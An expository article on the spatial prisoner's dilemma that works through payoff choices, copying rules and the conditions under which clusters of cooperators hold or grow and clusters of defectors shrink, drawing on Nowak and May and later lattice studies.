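# Clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors in the spatial prisoner's dilemma

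## The prisoner's dilemma on a lattice

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a model in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population according to their payoffs. Players sit on the sites of a grid, play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours only, and from time to time copy a neighbour, usually one with a higher payoff. Each player is either a cooperator or a defector and makes the same move against all its neighbours until it copies a different strategy. Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the model in 1992, and in their simulations cooperators survived among defectors even though the model included no memory, punishment or reputation.

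The usual explanation is that neighbouring cooperators earn payoffs from each other, whereas defectors earn them only from cooperators. According to Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, the cooperators' gains let a cluster persist although defectors exploit its edge. Once defection has spread through a neighbourhood, the defectors there have few or no cooperators left to exploit. Whether this explanation holds depends on the exact payoffs, the number of neighbours and the rule by which players copy each other based on those payoffs.

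### The payoffs

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both receive R if both cooperate, and both receive P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the late 1970s used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, a defector scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 each when they could have had 3.

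To limit the parameter space, most lattice studies reduce the four payoffs to one variable. Nowak and May set R = 1 and S = P = 0 and left T free to vary above 1. This game is called the weak prisoner's dilemma because a player facing a defector earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, so defecting has no strict advantage there. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) classifies two-player games by T − R and S − P. The first is positive and the second negative in the prisoner's dilemma, while both are positive in the snowdrift game, where the best reply is the opposite of the other player's move. The weak version has S − P = 0, so it lies on the border between the two games. Szabó and Fáth's 2007 review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, notes that Nowak and May found the same qualitative behaviour with S slightly below zero, which is some evidence that the simplification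 does little harm.

The other common choice is the donation game. A cooperator incurs a cost c and gives the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, compare the two versions by rescaling the donation game so that R = 1. Dividing everything by b − c gives T = 1 + r and S = −r, where r = c/(b − c). For b = 3 and c = 1, r is 0.5, so T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. The weak game with T = 1.5 has the same T, R and P, but a cooperator loses nothing when it meets a defector, instead of losing 0.5. At b = 51 and c = 1 the two games are much closer (T = 1.02, S = −0.02), though they never coincide. Berger (2009), in *Simple scaling of cooperation in donor-recipient games*, defines donation games as prisoner's dilemmas in which T − R equals P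 − S, meaning that a player gains the same amount by defecting against either opponent. In the weak game, a player gains T − 1 by defecting against a cooperator and nothing by defecting against a defector.

### A population without neighbourhoods

Suppose a share ρ of a large population cooperates, and each player plays z games with random partners. The average incomes are

cooperator: z[Rρ + S(1 − ρ)]

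defector: z[Tρ + P(1 − ρ)]

On average, a defector earns z[(T − R)ρ + (P − S)(1 − ρ)] more than a cooperator. Neither term can be negative, so defectors earn more whatever the proportion of cooperators. In the donation game, the difference is c per game. With b = 3 and c = 1, defectors average 1.5 per game and cooperators 0.5 when half the population cooperates. When one in ten cooperates, defectors average 0.3 and cooperators −0.7.

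If players copy those who earn more, ρ can only fall, even when the copying is noisy. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, 2005) gives the rate of change of ρ as −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh(lead/2K), where K measures the noise. This rate is negative for any K. In the weak version, the lead shrinks as cooperators become scarce, which slows the end of the decline but does not stop it.

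Defectors run out of cooperators here too, and their payoff falls towards P as they spread. This doesn't help cooperators, because everyone draws partners from the same pool, so cooperators' payoff falls as well. The second half of the explanation requires the loss to be local, so that defectors run out of cooperating neighbours while cooperators elsewhere keep theirs.

For cooperation to survive, players must keep the same partners, not just have few of them. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that the well-mixed result holds both when everyone plays everyone and when each player meets only z others but draws new ones every round. Doebeli and Hauert state the general requirement that cooperative acts must occur between cooperators more often than the population average would produce. A fixed lattice can meet this requirement even when players do not recognise one another.

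### Sites, neighbours and income

The standard set-up is a square grid with one player on each site. Simulations usually join the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom, so that every player has the same number of neighbours. On a four-neighbour lattice, each player plays against those above, below, left and right (the von Neumann neighbourhood). On an eight-neighbour lattice, it also plays against the diagonal neighbours (the Moore neighbourhood). *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026), for example, uses 100 × 100 sites with eight neighbours each, and starts every player as a cooperator or defector with equal probability.

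In each round, a player plays one game with every neighbour, using the same strategy against all of them, and adds up the payoffs. In the weak version of the game, a cooperator earns 1 for each cooperating neighbour and a defector earns T for each. Neither earns anything from a defecting neighbour.

On the four-neighbour lattice, a cooperator deep inside a block of cooperators earns 4 and a defector deep inside defector territory earns 0. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4T, the highest possible payoff. With equal numbers of cooperating neighbours, a defector earns more than a cooperator, so a cooperator can out-earn the defector next to it only by having more than T times as many cooperating neighbours. Clustering can help cooperators only by giving them this advantage in neighbours.

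### Two rules for copying

Nowak and May used the copy-the-best rule, in which all players compare their neighbours' incomes at once and each adopts the strategy of the highest earner. Segovia-Martin specifies that a player keeps its strategy unless its best neighbour earns strictly more than it does. Nothing is random after the starting pattern. A cooperator's income is a whole number and a defector's is a whole multiple of T, so changing T matters only when it crosses a ratio such as 4/3, 3/2 or 5/3, where a defector's income overtakes or falls below a cooperator's.

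Later work mostly uses noisy pairwise copying, which runs one event at a time:

1. Pick a player at random, then one of its neighbours at random.
2. Add up the income of each from all its games.
3. Let the player copy the neighbour with probability 1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]).

K is the noise in the copying rule. As K approaches zero, the player copies a neighbour who earns more and never one who earns less. When K is very large, the player copies with a probability of about one half, whatever the payoffs. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, use the inverse of noise, which they call the strength of selection. "Weak selection" is the limit in which payoffs barely affect copying.

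Two borders between cooperators and defectors illustrate the formula on the four-neighbour lattice with T = 1.05 and K = 0.4. Along a straight border, a cooperator in the front row has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it has one and earns 1.05. If the defector compares itself with this cooperator, the exponent is (1.05 − 3)/0.4 = −4.875, so it copies the cooperator with probability 1/(1 + 0.0076), or 99.2%. Along a diagonal border, which is a staircase on the grid, cooperators and defectors at the border each have two cooperating neighbours, so a cooperator earns 2 and a defector 2.10.

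| Border | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Defector copies cooperator | Cooperator copies defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3 | 1.05 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Diagonal | 2 | 2.10 | 43.8% | 56.2% |

At the same temptation, the border between the same two strategies can move in opposite directions depending on its shape. Under copy-the-best, however, a diagonal border freezes. The edge cooperator also sees the cooperator behind it, who earns 4, and keeps cooperating, while the defector sees nobody who earns more than 2.10 and keeps defecting. Pairwise copying differs because a player compares itself only with the one neighbour it happened to pick.

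The effect of K depends on the size of the payoffs. In the formula above, doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving K. Berger shows that the unit of payoff does not affect most selection rules, but does affect those that take an exponential of payoffs. The unit does not affect copy-the-best, because that rule depends only on who earns most.

Both rules are still commonly used. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025), for example, runs the weak prisoner's dilemma on a four-neighbour lattice under each rule.

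### No foresight and no deaths

Strategies in these models spread only by copying. A player cannot adopt a strategy that no neighbour has, so changes happen only at the borders between cooperators and defectors. A population made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors therefore never changes, and these are the two absorbing states. They would no longer be absorbing with even a small rate of mutation, in which players occasionally switch strategies at random.

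A finite population that changes only by noisy copying must eventually become all cooperators or all defectors, but the waiting time grows very rapidly with the number of players, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. In studies of large lattices, saying that cooperators "survive" usually means that their share settles around a steady level for as long as the simulation runs. Work on weak selection uses another standard. If payoffs had no influence, a single cooperator placed at random among N − 1 defectors would take over with probability 1/N, and Wang and colleagues count selection as favouring cooperation when payoffs raise the probability above that. The two standards can easily lead to different conclusions about the same lattice.

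Hauert and Szabó stress that players cannot anticipate what they will earn after copying a strategy. At the straight border above, a defector that earned 1.05 copied a cooperator that earned 3. It still has one cooperating neighbour, so as a cooperator it earns 1, and it will gain from the switch only if the players beside it switch too. A player who worked out its best reply to its present neighbours would never make this move, because defection always earns at least as much when the neighbours' strategies are fixed. Cooperation can spread on the lattice because players copy strategies that earned more for others, even when they lack the neighbours that made those strategies successful.

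A low payoff does not remove a player either. A defector with four defecting neighbours gets a payoff of zero and still keeps its site, round after round. Its payoff matters only when a cooperator with a higher one comes to be next to it. Doebeli and Hauert note that copying can be read as imitation or as reproduction. On the second reading, the neighbour's offspring takes over the site, and this is the only way a player ever disappears. "Nobody left to exploit" therefore means that defectors become easy to displace.

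### Self-play

Some early models, including versions of Nowak and May's, have each player also play one game against itself. In the weak version, this adds 1 to a cooperator's income and nothing to a defector's, which shifts the thresholds considerably. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998) gives the incomes of players with four cooperating neighbours as 4T for a defector and 5 for a cooperator. A lone defector therefore earns more than such a cooperator only if T exceeds 5/4, whereas without self-play T only has to exceed 1.

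On the eight-neighbour lattice with copy-the-best, a straight front of cooperators advances as long as a front-row cooperator earns more than the defector facing it, which earns 3T. The cooperator earns 5 without self-play and 6 with it, so including self-play raises the upper limit on T from 5/3 to 2.

Noisy copying widens the gap between models with and without self-play further. With four neighbours, self-play and K = 0.5, Szabó and Tőke found that cooperators died out only above T = 1.664. Without self-play, *Evolutionary games on graphs* puts the extinction threshold at 1.0728 for K = 0.4. Szabó and colleagues' curve of thresholds peaks before K = 0.4, so the threshold at K = 0.5 is lower. Most of the temptation that cooperators withstood in Szabó and Tőke's model was therefore due to self-play. Recent lattice studies such as Segovia-Martin's leave self-play out, but it is still studied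 in its own right. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025), for example, includes it in a donation game on networks.

Without self-play, cooperators survive over such a narrow range of T that the choice between the weak version and the donation game can determine whether they persist. At K = 0.1 on the four-neighbour lattice, they persist in the weak version at T = 1.03. In the donation game, Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators die out once r exceeds 0.0211, which corresponds to T = 1.021. Cooperators therefore survive only if the benefit to the neighbour is at least about 48 times the cost to the cooperator.

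## How a compact group of cooperators is protected

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns only from its links to other cooperators, so a group of cooperators earns more when its members have more links to each other. A compact cluster is a connected group with many links inside it and few to defectors.

### Counting links

Take a square block of n × n cooperators on the four-neighbour lattice, with defectors all around it. Its n² members have four neighbours each, which makes 4n² places where a member meets a neighbour. In 4n of these, n along each side of the square, the neighbour is a defector and the member earns nothing. Each of the others pays 1, so the mean income is

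(4n² − 4n)/n² = 4(1 − 1/n)

A lone cooperator earns 0. The mean is 2 in a 2 × 2 block, 2.67 in a 3 × 3 block and 3.6 in a 10 × 10 block, and it approaches 4 as the block grows. Shape matters as well as size:

| Nine cooperators | Links inside the group | Links to defectors | Mean income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered singly | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| In a straight row | 8 | 20 | 1.78 |
| In a 3 × 3 block | 12 | 12 | 2.67 |

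Each defector bordering a square block of cooperators touches one cooperator and earns T. If T is below 2, the members of any block of 2 × 2 or larger therefore earn more on average than the defectors around them. However, each player compares its own income with its neighbours' incomes rather than comparing group averages, and only players at the edge have neighbours with a different strategy.

### The edge of a row

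A cluster's average payoff can be misleading. On a line, where each player has two neighbours, the cooperators at the two ends of a row of m earn 1 each and the rest earn 2, for a mean of 2(1 − 1/m). A row of 100 cooperators therefore averages 1.98. When T = 1.05, the defector at either end earns 1.05, which is less than that average but more than the 1 earned by the cooperator next to it.

Under pairwise copying, the row still shrinks. At each end, a cooperator earning 1 faces a defector earning T, however long the row is. With K = 0.4 and T = 1.05, the cooperator copies the defector in 53.1% of such comparisons, and the defector copies the cooperator in 46.9%. The border therefore moves both ways but on average shifts toward the cooperators. Without noise, it moves only in that direction. In the donation game, the end cooperator earns b − 2c and the defector beside it earns b, so the defector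 earns more however large the benefit b is.

Under copy-the-best, a row of three or more cooperators survives if T is below 2, because each end cooperator has an inner neighbour that earns 2. But the row cannot grow, because the only cooperator next to the bordering defector earns 1, which is less than T.

### Flat and ragged edges

On a two-dimensional lattice where each site has four neighbours, a cooperator on a flat edge of the cluster has three cooperating neighbours, one behind it and one on either side. Its payoff is therefore 3, well above the T earned by the defector facing it.

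A cooperator that advances beyond that edge raises the income of the defectors it competes with. Suppose one defector in the row facing the cooperators copies the cooperator next to it. It now sticks out from the edge and earns 1, because it has only one cooperating neighbour. The defectors to its left and right each touch two cooperators, the newcomer and the one across the edge, so their income rises from T to 2T.

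With T = 1.05 and K = 0.4, the newcomer earns 1 and the two defectors beside it earn 2.10 each. On its turn to copy, the newcomer goes back to defecting with a probability of about 60%. Each of those two defectors starts cooperating with a probability of about 24% on its own turn, almost entirely by copying the cooperator behind it, who earns 3. The odds are therefore about five to four that the newcomer goes back to defecting before either of them starts cooperating. Above T = 3/2, the two defectors each earn 2T, which is more than the 3 earned by the cooperator behind them, and without noise they never start cooperating.

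Pairwise copying makes edges ragged because players switch one at a time. Under copy-the-best, a whole flat front advances in the same round and stays flat, which favours the cooperators. (Critics later attacked this assumption that everyone copies at once.)

Defectors can still survive at the corners of a cluster. In a 2 × 2 block on the four-neighbour lattice, each cooperator earns 2 and each bordering defector earns T, so all eight bordering defectors switch if T is below 2. This leaves a notch at each of the four corners, where a defector touches two cooperators and earns 2T. Once the cluster has grown further outwards, the cooperators next to the notch earn 3, and the defector in it copies them only if T is below 3/2. Above that, the notches stay open. *Spatial Games*, a textbook chapter (Nowak, 2006), reports that when T is between 3/2 and 2, clusters expand only horizontally and vertically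 and leave a pattern like a railway network.

### The 3 × 3 block

The standard worked example is a 3 × 3 block of cooperators on the eight-neighbour lattice. These are the incomes in the block and in the ring of defectors around it:

```
T    2T   3T   2T   T
2T   3    5    3    2T
3T   5    8    5    3T
2T   3    5    3    2T
T    2T   3T   2T   T
```

The cooperator in the centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. Those in the middle of a side earn 5 and those at the corners earn 3. The best-placed defectors face the middle of a side and earn 3T. Under copy-the-best, these payoffs give three thresholds for T.

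When T is below 3/2, the block grows into a 5 × 5 block in one round. Even the defector diagonally outside each corner switches to cooperation, because the corner cooperator's payoff of 3 is higher than the 2T that each of that defector's defecting neighbors receives.

When T is between 3/2 and 5/3, those four diagonal defectors keep defecting. The other twelve in the ring still switch, since each touches a cooperator earning 5 and no defector earns more than 3T, which is less than 5. The block becomes a 5 × 5 square without its corners, with 21 cooperators, and keeps growing.

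Between 5/3 and 8/3, no player changes strategy. The defectors facing the sides earn more than any cooperator they touch, so they keep defecting. The side cooperators now earn less than the defectors facing them, and the corner cooperators earn even less. But they all touch the centre cooperator, which earns 8, more than any of their other neighbours, so they copy it and keep cooperating.

When T is above 8/3, 3T is more than 8, so the eight outer cooperators defect. This leaves the centre with no cooperating neighbours, and it defects in the next round.

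In the range where the block holds without growing, the cooperators at its edge do worse than the defectors exploiting them. They keep cooperating because they copy a cooperator in a better position. If they compared themselves only with the defectors facing them, they would defect.

Smaller groups have no such player in the middle. In a 2 × 2 block, each cooperator earns 3 and the highest-earning defector outside it earns 2T, so the block grows below T = 3/2 and disappears above it. A 2 × 3 block has two members who earn 5, but each of them borders a defector who earns 3T, so the block grows below T = 5/3 and disappears above it. A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears after one round. A rectangle can persist without growing only if both sides are at least three players long.

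### What Nowak and May found

Nowak and May worked out thresholds of this kind in papers from 1992 and 1993, alongside computer simulations. May's *Necessity and Chance*, an overview written shortly afterwards, describes their main version, an eight-neighbour lattice with self-play. In this version, clusters of cooperators grow for values of T up to 2.

Just below that limit, between T = 1.8 and T = 2, clusters of cooperators kept growing, colliding and breaking up, so the pattern never settled. But the share of cooperators stayed close to 0.318 for almost any starting arrangement.

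Nowak gives the equivalent range of T without self-play as 8/5 to 5/3, with a cooperator share of about 0.30. Cooperators advance along a flat edge when T is below 5/3. But a defector in a right-angled recess touches five cooperators and earns 5T. Once T passes 8/5, this is more than 8, the most any cooperator can earn, and every cooperator touching that defector copies it. Within this range, cooperators therefore gain ground along flat edges but lose it again where their advance leaves a recess.

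When Nowak and May started with a single defector among cooperators, the disturbed region grew symmetrically and was a complete square after every round whose number was a power of two. May reports that a rough calculation of the fraction of cooperators inside this region gave 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. He and Nowak did not know why the same figure fit the irregular patterns that grew from random starts.

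Nowak describes a "walker", a cluster of ten cooperators that moves across a field of defectors when T is between 3/2 and 5/3. When two walkers collide, they can set off an expansion in all directions.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein similarly analysed groups of five, made up of a player and its four neighbours. From the local payoffs they derived conditions for invasion and coexistence, which divide the possible payoffs into five regimes. They used this analysis to verify simulation results from the 1993 paper. Cooperators are a majority living in large domains in some regimes, and a minority in others, where they live in small clusters or in small domains that keep changing.

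### Holding and expanding

"Clusters protect cooperators" can mean that a cluster resists invasion or that it expands. These are different claims with different conditions, and the difference is easier to see with all four payoffs in place. On the eight-neighbour lattice, a cooperator in the middle of a side earns 5R + 3S and the defector facing it earns 3T + 5P. The centre earns 8R. Under copy-the-best, the 3 × 3 block

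grows outwards from its sides if 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P

holds if 8R > 3T + 5P

S, the payoff to a cooperator who meets a defector, appears only in the first condition. It affects whether the block can grow but not whether it can hold, because the cooperator at the centre never meets a defector.

Axelrod's tournament payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) fall between the two conditions. The side cooperator earns 15, the defector facing it earns 20, and the central cooperator earns 24. With these payoffs, a 3 × 3 block would persist indefinitely without growing.

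The donation game has a similar gap between the conditions for a block to grow and to hold. A side cooperator earns 5b − 8c against the defector's 3b, so the block grows only if c/b is below 1/4. The centre earns 8b − 8c, so the block holds up to c/b = 5/8. McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011) give both limits in *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*. They mainly study players who respond to visible markers on others, but they also ran the game without markers on a 200 × 200 lattice. About 90% of players cooperated when c/b was below 1/4. Above 1/4, defectors took over most of the lattice and left only small islands of cooperators, even though a block can hold up to 5/8.

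Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games*, tested how far the fate of a small block predicts the fate of a population. Hauert set R = 1 and P = 0, varied S and T, and started 51 × 51 lattices with either 20% or 80% cooperators placed at random. The growth conditions for S below zero are:

| Lattice | What has to grow | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours | Corners of a 2 × 2 or larger block | T < 2 + 2S |
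| Eight neighbours | Edges of a 3 × 3 or larger block | T < 5/3 + S |

These lines roughly separated the payoffs at which cooperators persisted from those at which they nearly vanished. Hauert recommends the isolated 3 × 3 block as a rule of thumb for predicting the long-term outcome. But the test was coarse for the prisoner's dilemma. Hauert varied S and T in steps of 0.2, so only three of the sampled prisoner's dilemmas with S below zero lie inside the eight-neighbour growth region. In the donation game, both conditions in the table reduce to c/b < 1/4, so by this measure the larger neighbourhood does not help cooperators.

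Hauert also found many cooperators beyond the growth limits when the lattice started with 80% cooperators. These were static islands, blocks that formed in the first few rounds and could hold but not grow. The islands survived under copy-the-best, whether players copied all at once or one by one, but disappeared when players copied any better-earning neighbour with a probability proportional to the difference in income. This would be expected from the incomes in the block, because a cooperator on the block's side that can copy any higher earner will eventually copy the defector facing it, and a block that cannot grow never regains the lost site.

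McAvity and colleagues' runs with mutation also support this. When players changed strategy at random with a probability of one in a thousand, cooperation in the game without markers fell to zero or nearly zero at a c/b of about 1/4, the limit for growth.

Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, criticise describing the dilemma with a single number. They separate "greed", the gain from exploiting a cooperator (T − R), from "fear", the loss from being exploited (P − S). They ran 1,000 simulations on an eight-neighbour lattice for each combination of 51 greed values, 51 fear values and five starting shares of cooperators. Greed and fear had clearly different effects on cooperation, although every player followed the same copying rule.

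The two conditions for the 3 × 3 block supply one reason. Rearranged, they say that the block

grows if 2(R − P) > 3(greed + fear)

holds if 5(R − P) > 3 × greed

Equal increases in greed and fear have the same effect on whether a cluster of cooperators can grow along a flat side, but fear doesn't affect whether the cluster holds. A 3 × 3 block holds at every combination that Kitts and colleagues tried, since they never set greed higher than R − P. They also stress how sensitive the outcome is to the starting arrangement, especially to whether it contains at least one large enough cluster of cooperators. The size needed depends on the payoffs and the copying rule.

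### How stray cooperators break a block

The limit of 8/3 applies to a block surrounded only by defectors. Other cooperators nearby make the block less safe because they raise the payoffs of the defectors in between.

With T = 1.7 on the eight-neighbour lattice, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators should hold easily, because its centre earns 8 and the defector facing the middle of a side earns only 3T = 5.1. But if two stray cooperators happen to touch that defector on the side away from the block, it earns 5T = 8.5. The three cooperators on that side of the block all touch this defector, so they switch to defection. The remaining 2 × 3 block has no protected centre and disappears in the next round, even if the strays were there for only one round. A single stray would have raised the defector's payoff to only 4T = 6.8, and 4T stays below the centre's 8 whenever T is below 2.

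The position of a gap determines whether the block survives. If one corner of the 3 × 3 block is missing, the defector there touches three cooperators and earns 5.1. The centre cooperator earns 7, so the defector copies it and completes the block. But a defector in the middle of a side touches five cooperators and earns 8.5. All five copy it, and two rounds later no cooperators are left.

These accidents are common in a random start. If cooperators and defectors are equally likely, a lattice of 10,000 sites begins with about 20 potential blocks, each centred on a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperate. A defector facing the middle of one side of a block already has three cooperating neighbours. There is a 26/32, or 81%, chance that two or more of its other five neighbours also cooperate, in which case it earns at least 5T. Most potential blocks are therefore likely to break in the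 first round once T is above 8/5.

Segovia-Martin ran the weak game 1,000 times for 100 rounds under copy-the-best at each value of T between 1 and 2, then used a program to sort the remaining clusters of cooperators by shape. The average share of cooperators was 0.43 at T = 1.60, 0.21 at T = 1.65, and about 0.0002 at T = 1.67, just past 5/3. That last figure is roughly two cooperators per lattice on average. Since the smallest lasting block has nine, at most about one run in four can have ended with any cooperators. Above 5/3, every cluster that lasted was a filled rectangle with sides of at least three.

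Segovia-Martin argues that the collapse is "kinetic", meaning that it happens because durable blocks rarely form, not because they suddenly lose the ability to survive. The evidence for this is strong above T = 5/3. A finished block survives equally well at T = 1.7 and T = 1.9, so cooperators must be scarce because few blocks are ever finished.

The account of what happens just below 5/3 is less convincing. Segovia-Martin treats 5 − 3T as the speed at which a cluster's edge advances and infers that growth slows as T approaches 5/3. But under copy-the-best, a flat edge advances one site per round whenever 5 exceeds 3T, however small the difference. The runs at T = 1.66 ended with about 65 clusters, nearly all still changing. Segovia-Martin reads these as domains that had not finished growing, but Nowak describes constant change as the permanent state between 8/5 and 5/3. The average of 0.21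 is below Nowak's 0.30, perhaps because it includes runs in which no cluster survived the first few rounds.

### Stars on random networks

Segovia-Martin repeated the simulations on a random network in which each player again has eight neighbours. A player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other on a lattice but almost never on a large random network, so square blocks cannot form there.

Cooperation declined at a much lower T there than on the lattice. The share of cooperators was about 0.92 up to T = 1.10 but only 0.19 at T = 1.45, when a large majority on the lattice still cooperated. From T = 1.55 to 1.95 it stayed around 0.001, several times the share on the lattice just past its collapse. From about T = 1.6, more than 80% of the surviving clusters were stars. The simplest star has one cooperator as its hub and eight cooperating neighbours as its leaves. The other common type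 has two linked hubs and 14 leaves.

By link count, a star is about as far from compact as a connected group can be. Its nine members share only 8 links and have 56 to defectors, whereas a 3 × 3 block on the eight-neighbour lattice has 20 links inside and 32 to defectors. Each leaf earns 1, from the hub alone, which is less than any defector it touches, since those earn at least T. An isolated star still holds for any T below 8, while the block holds only up to 8/3. The star holds because every leaf touches the hub, which earns 8, while the surrounding defectors each touch just one leaf and earn only T. A defector on the flat side of a block can exploit three cooperators.

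Under copy-the-best, a group of cooperators can survive without being compact, as long as each player at its edge has a cooperating neighbour who earns more than any defector next to that player. Compactness matters for growth, because a defector switches only if a cooperator at the edge earns more than it does. In a star, where each outer cooperator (a leaf) touches only the central one, the leaves never earn that much. A star cannot survive under pairwise copying, because a leaf compares itself with one neighbour at a time, and seven of its eight neighbours are defectors who earn more than it does.

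## Why a spreading defector lowers its own income

The second half of the usual explanation is that a defector loses the cooperators it lives on when its neighbours copy it. The argument has five steps:

1. A defector earns only from cooperating neighbours.
2. Because it earns more than they do, some of them copy it.
3. Each neighbour that copies it stops paying it, so its income falls.
4. Its income drops below that of a cooperator next to it.
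5. A defector then copies that cooperator, and cooperators regain the site.

The payoffs in the weak prisoner's dilemma imply that a defector loses T for every neighbour that switches from cooperating to defecting. A spreading defector causes this loss because players on the lattice copy the same neighbours they play against. If players copied strangers instead, a successful defector could keep its cooperating neighbours. The other steps in the argument hold for some payoffs and copying rules but not others, and defectors can survive even when all five steps hold.

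### From one defector to two

In Szabó and Tőke's model, for example, each player plays against its four neighbours and itself. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4T. Each of the four cooperators around it earns 4, from its three cooperating neighbours and the game with itself. Since T is above 1, the defector earns more than any of them, and eventually one of them copies it.

When a lone defector spreads to a neighbouring site, the two defectors have three cooperating neighbours each, so each earns 3T. The six cooperators around the pair touch one defector each and still earn 4. If T is below 4/3, they earn more than the defectors, and one of the pair soon goes back to cooperating. The other then has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4T again, since these models have no physical resource that could be used up. The survivor is as likely to be the copy as the original, so about half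 of these cycles move the defector by one site.

Szabó and Tőke call these small groups "gangs" and show a snapshot of them at T = 1.222 and K = 0.1, scattered over a lattice of cooperators. The gangs wander at random. Two that collide can merge, and because players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less, a gang can also split in two or vanish. Gangs tend to stay small at these values, because the copying formula makes a pair about 28 times as likely to shrink to one defector as to grow to three. But a lone defector copies a cooperator in only about one comparison in 7,000, so gangs rarely vanish on their own.

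Szabó and Tőke write that a lone defector has the highest payoff in the system. With self-play, this is true only if T is above 5/4, but their snapshot uses T = 1.222. The error doesn't matter under pairwise copying, because the defector's neighbours earn 4, less than the defector, and never compare its payoff with that of a cooperator further away.

They also compare the defector's loss of income to retaliation by tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then repeats its partner's previous move. In both cases, a defector soon faces a neighbour that defects back. But the neighbour on the lattice switches because the defector beside it earned more, and it then defects against its three cooperating neighbours too, which tit-for-tat would not do. The switch also changes the neighbour's income from 4 to 3T, which is a loss whenever the pair is going to shrink.

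### The same pair without self-play

Without self-play, the cooperators beside the pair earn 3 instead of 4, while each defector still earns 3T. Both have three cooperating neighbours, since the defector's fourth neighbour is its partner and the cooperator's fourth is the defector it touches. The pair therefore loses only if T is below 1, which is outside the prisoner's dilemma.

The same comparison works for any defector on the four-neighbour lattice. A cooperator next to a defector has at most three cooperating neighbours, so it earns at most 3, or 4 with self-play. The last column gives the chance that a defector copies such a cooperator after comparing itself with it, at T = 1.05 and K = 0.4 without self-play.

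| Defector's cooperating neighbours | Its income | Earns less than the cooperator if T is below | The same limit with self-play | Chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4T | 3/4 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 3T | 1 | 4/3 | 40.7% |
| 2 | 2T | 3/2 | 2 | 90.5% |
| 1 | T | 3 | 4 | 99.2% |

Without self-play, two of a defector's four cooperating neighbours must switch to defection before a cooperator beside it can earn more than the defector, and even then only if T is below 3/2.

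*Evolutionary games on graphs* also describes the wandering defectors in the model without self-play. Parent and offspring reduce each other's income, one of them soon disappears, and the survivor produces another offspring. The review gives the range for this as T between 7/8 and 1, which applies to eight neighbours. For four neighbours, the range is 3/4 to 1. Both ranges are below the values of T that make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

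Self-play not only moves a threshold but also changes when a player gains by defecting. A player with m cooperating neighbours earns m + 1 by cooperating and mT by defecting, so defecting earns more only if T is above 1 + 1/m. Below T = 5/4, no player gains by defecting, whatever its neighbours do. Between 5/4 and 4/3, only a player whose four neighbours all cooperate gains. A pair of defectors therefore shrinks exactly when the second defector would have earned more by continuing to cooperate. The gangs in the snapshot come from a game where no player gains by defecting against its present neighbours, so although the arithmetic is correct, they are weak evidence about what happens to defectors in a real prisoner's dilemma.

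### Larger groups

The argument is stronger for larger groups of defectors. In a 2 × 2 block, each defector has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, while the cooperators around the block earn 3 without self-play. The block therefore loses members if T is below 3/2, a threshold well inside the prisoner's dilemma range.

An n × n block of defectors has 4n links to cooperators, each worth T, and n² members to share the proceeds. The mean income is

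4nT/n² = 4T/n

A defector's mean income is 4T when it is alone, 2T in a 2 × 2 block and 0.4T in a 10 × 10 block. The total income of an n × n block of defectors, 4nT, rises as the block grows, but the mean falls because the number of members grows faster than the length of the edge. In a block of cooperators, the mean rises towards 4 as the block grows.

As with cooperators, individual defectors' incomes differ widely from the mean. In a block of 3 × 3 or more, a defector at a corner earns 2T, one along a side earns T and one inside earns nothing. Each cooperator bordering the block earns 3. If T is below 3/2, every defector on the edge earns less than the cooperators it touches. If T is between 3/2 and 3, the corner defectors earn more than those cooperators and the side defectors earn less. The defectors inside earn the least of any players on the lattice, but they have no cooperator to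 copy until the edge of the block retreats to them.

Defectors' income recovers when their cluster shrinks. Suppose one defector in a 2 × 2 block switches to cooperation under pairwise copying without noise, leaving an L of three. The defector in the bend has two cooperating neighbours and can switch next. If it does, the remaining two defectors touch only diagonally, so they are not neighbours on this lattice. Each now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4T, twice what each defector earned in the original block, and neighbouring cooperators will soon copy them both.

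### When players copy the best neighbour

Under copy-the-best, neighbours may never copy a successful defector. In the version with self-play and T below 5/4, each cooperator beside a lone defector also has cooperating neighbours who earn 5. This is more than the defector's 4T, so the cooperator keeps cooperating. The defector's neighbours earn no more than 4, so it keeps defecting. The defector therefore stays on its site without spreading, and its income doesn't fall.

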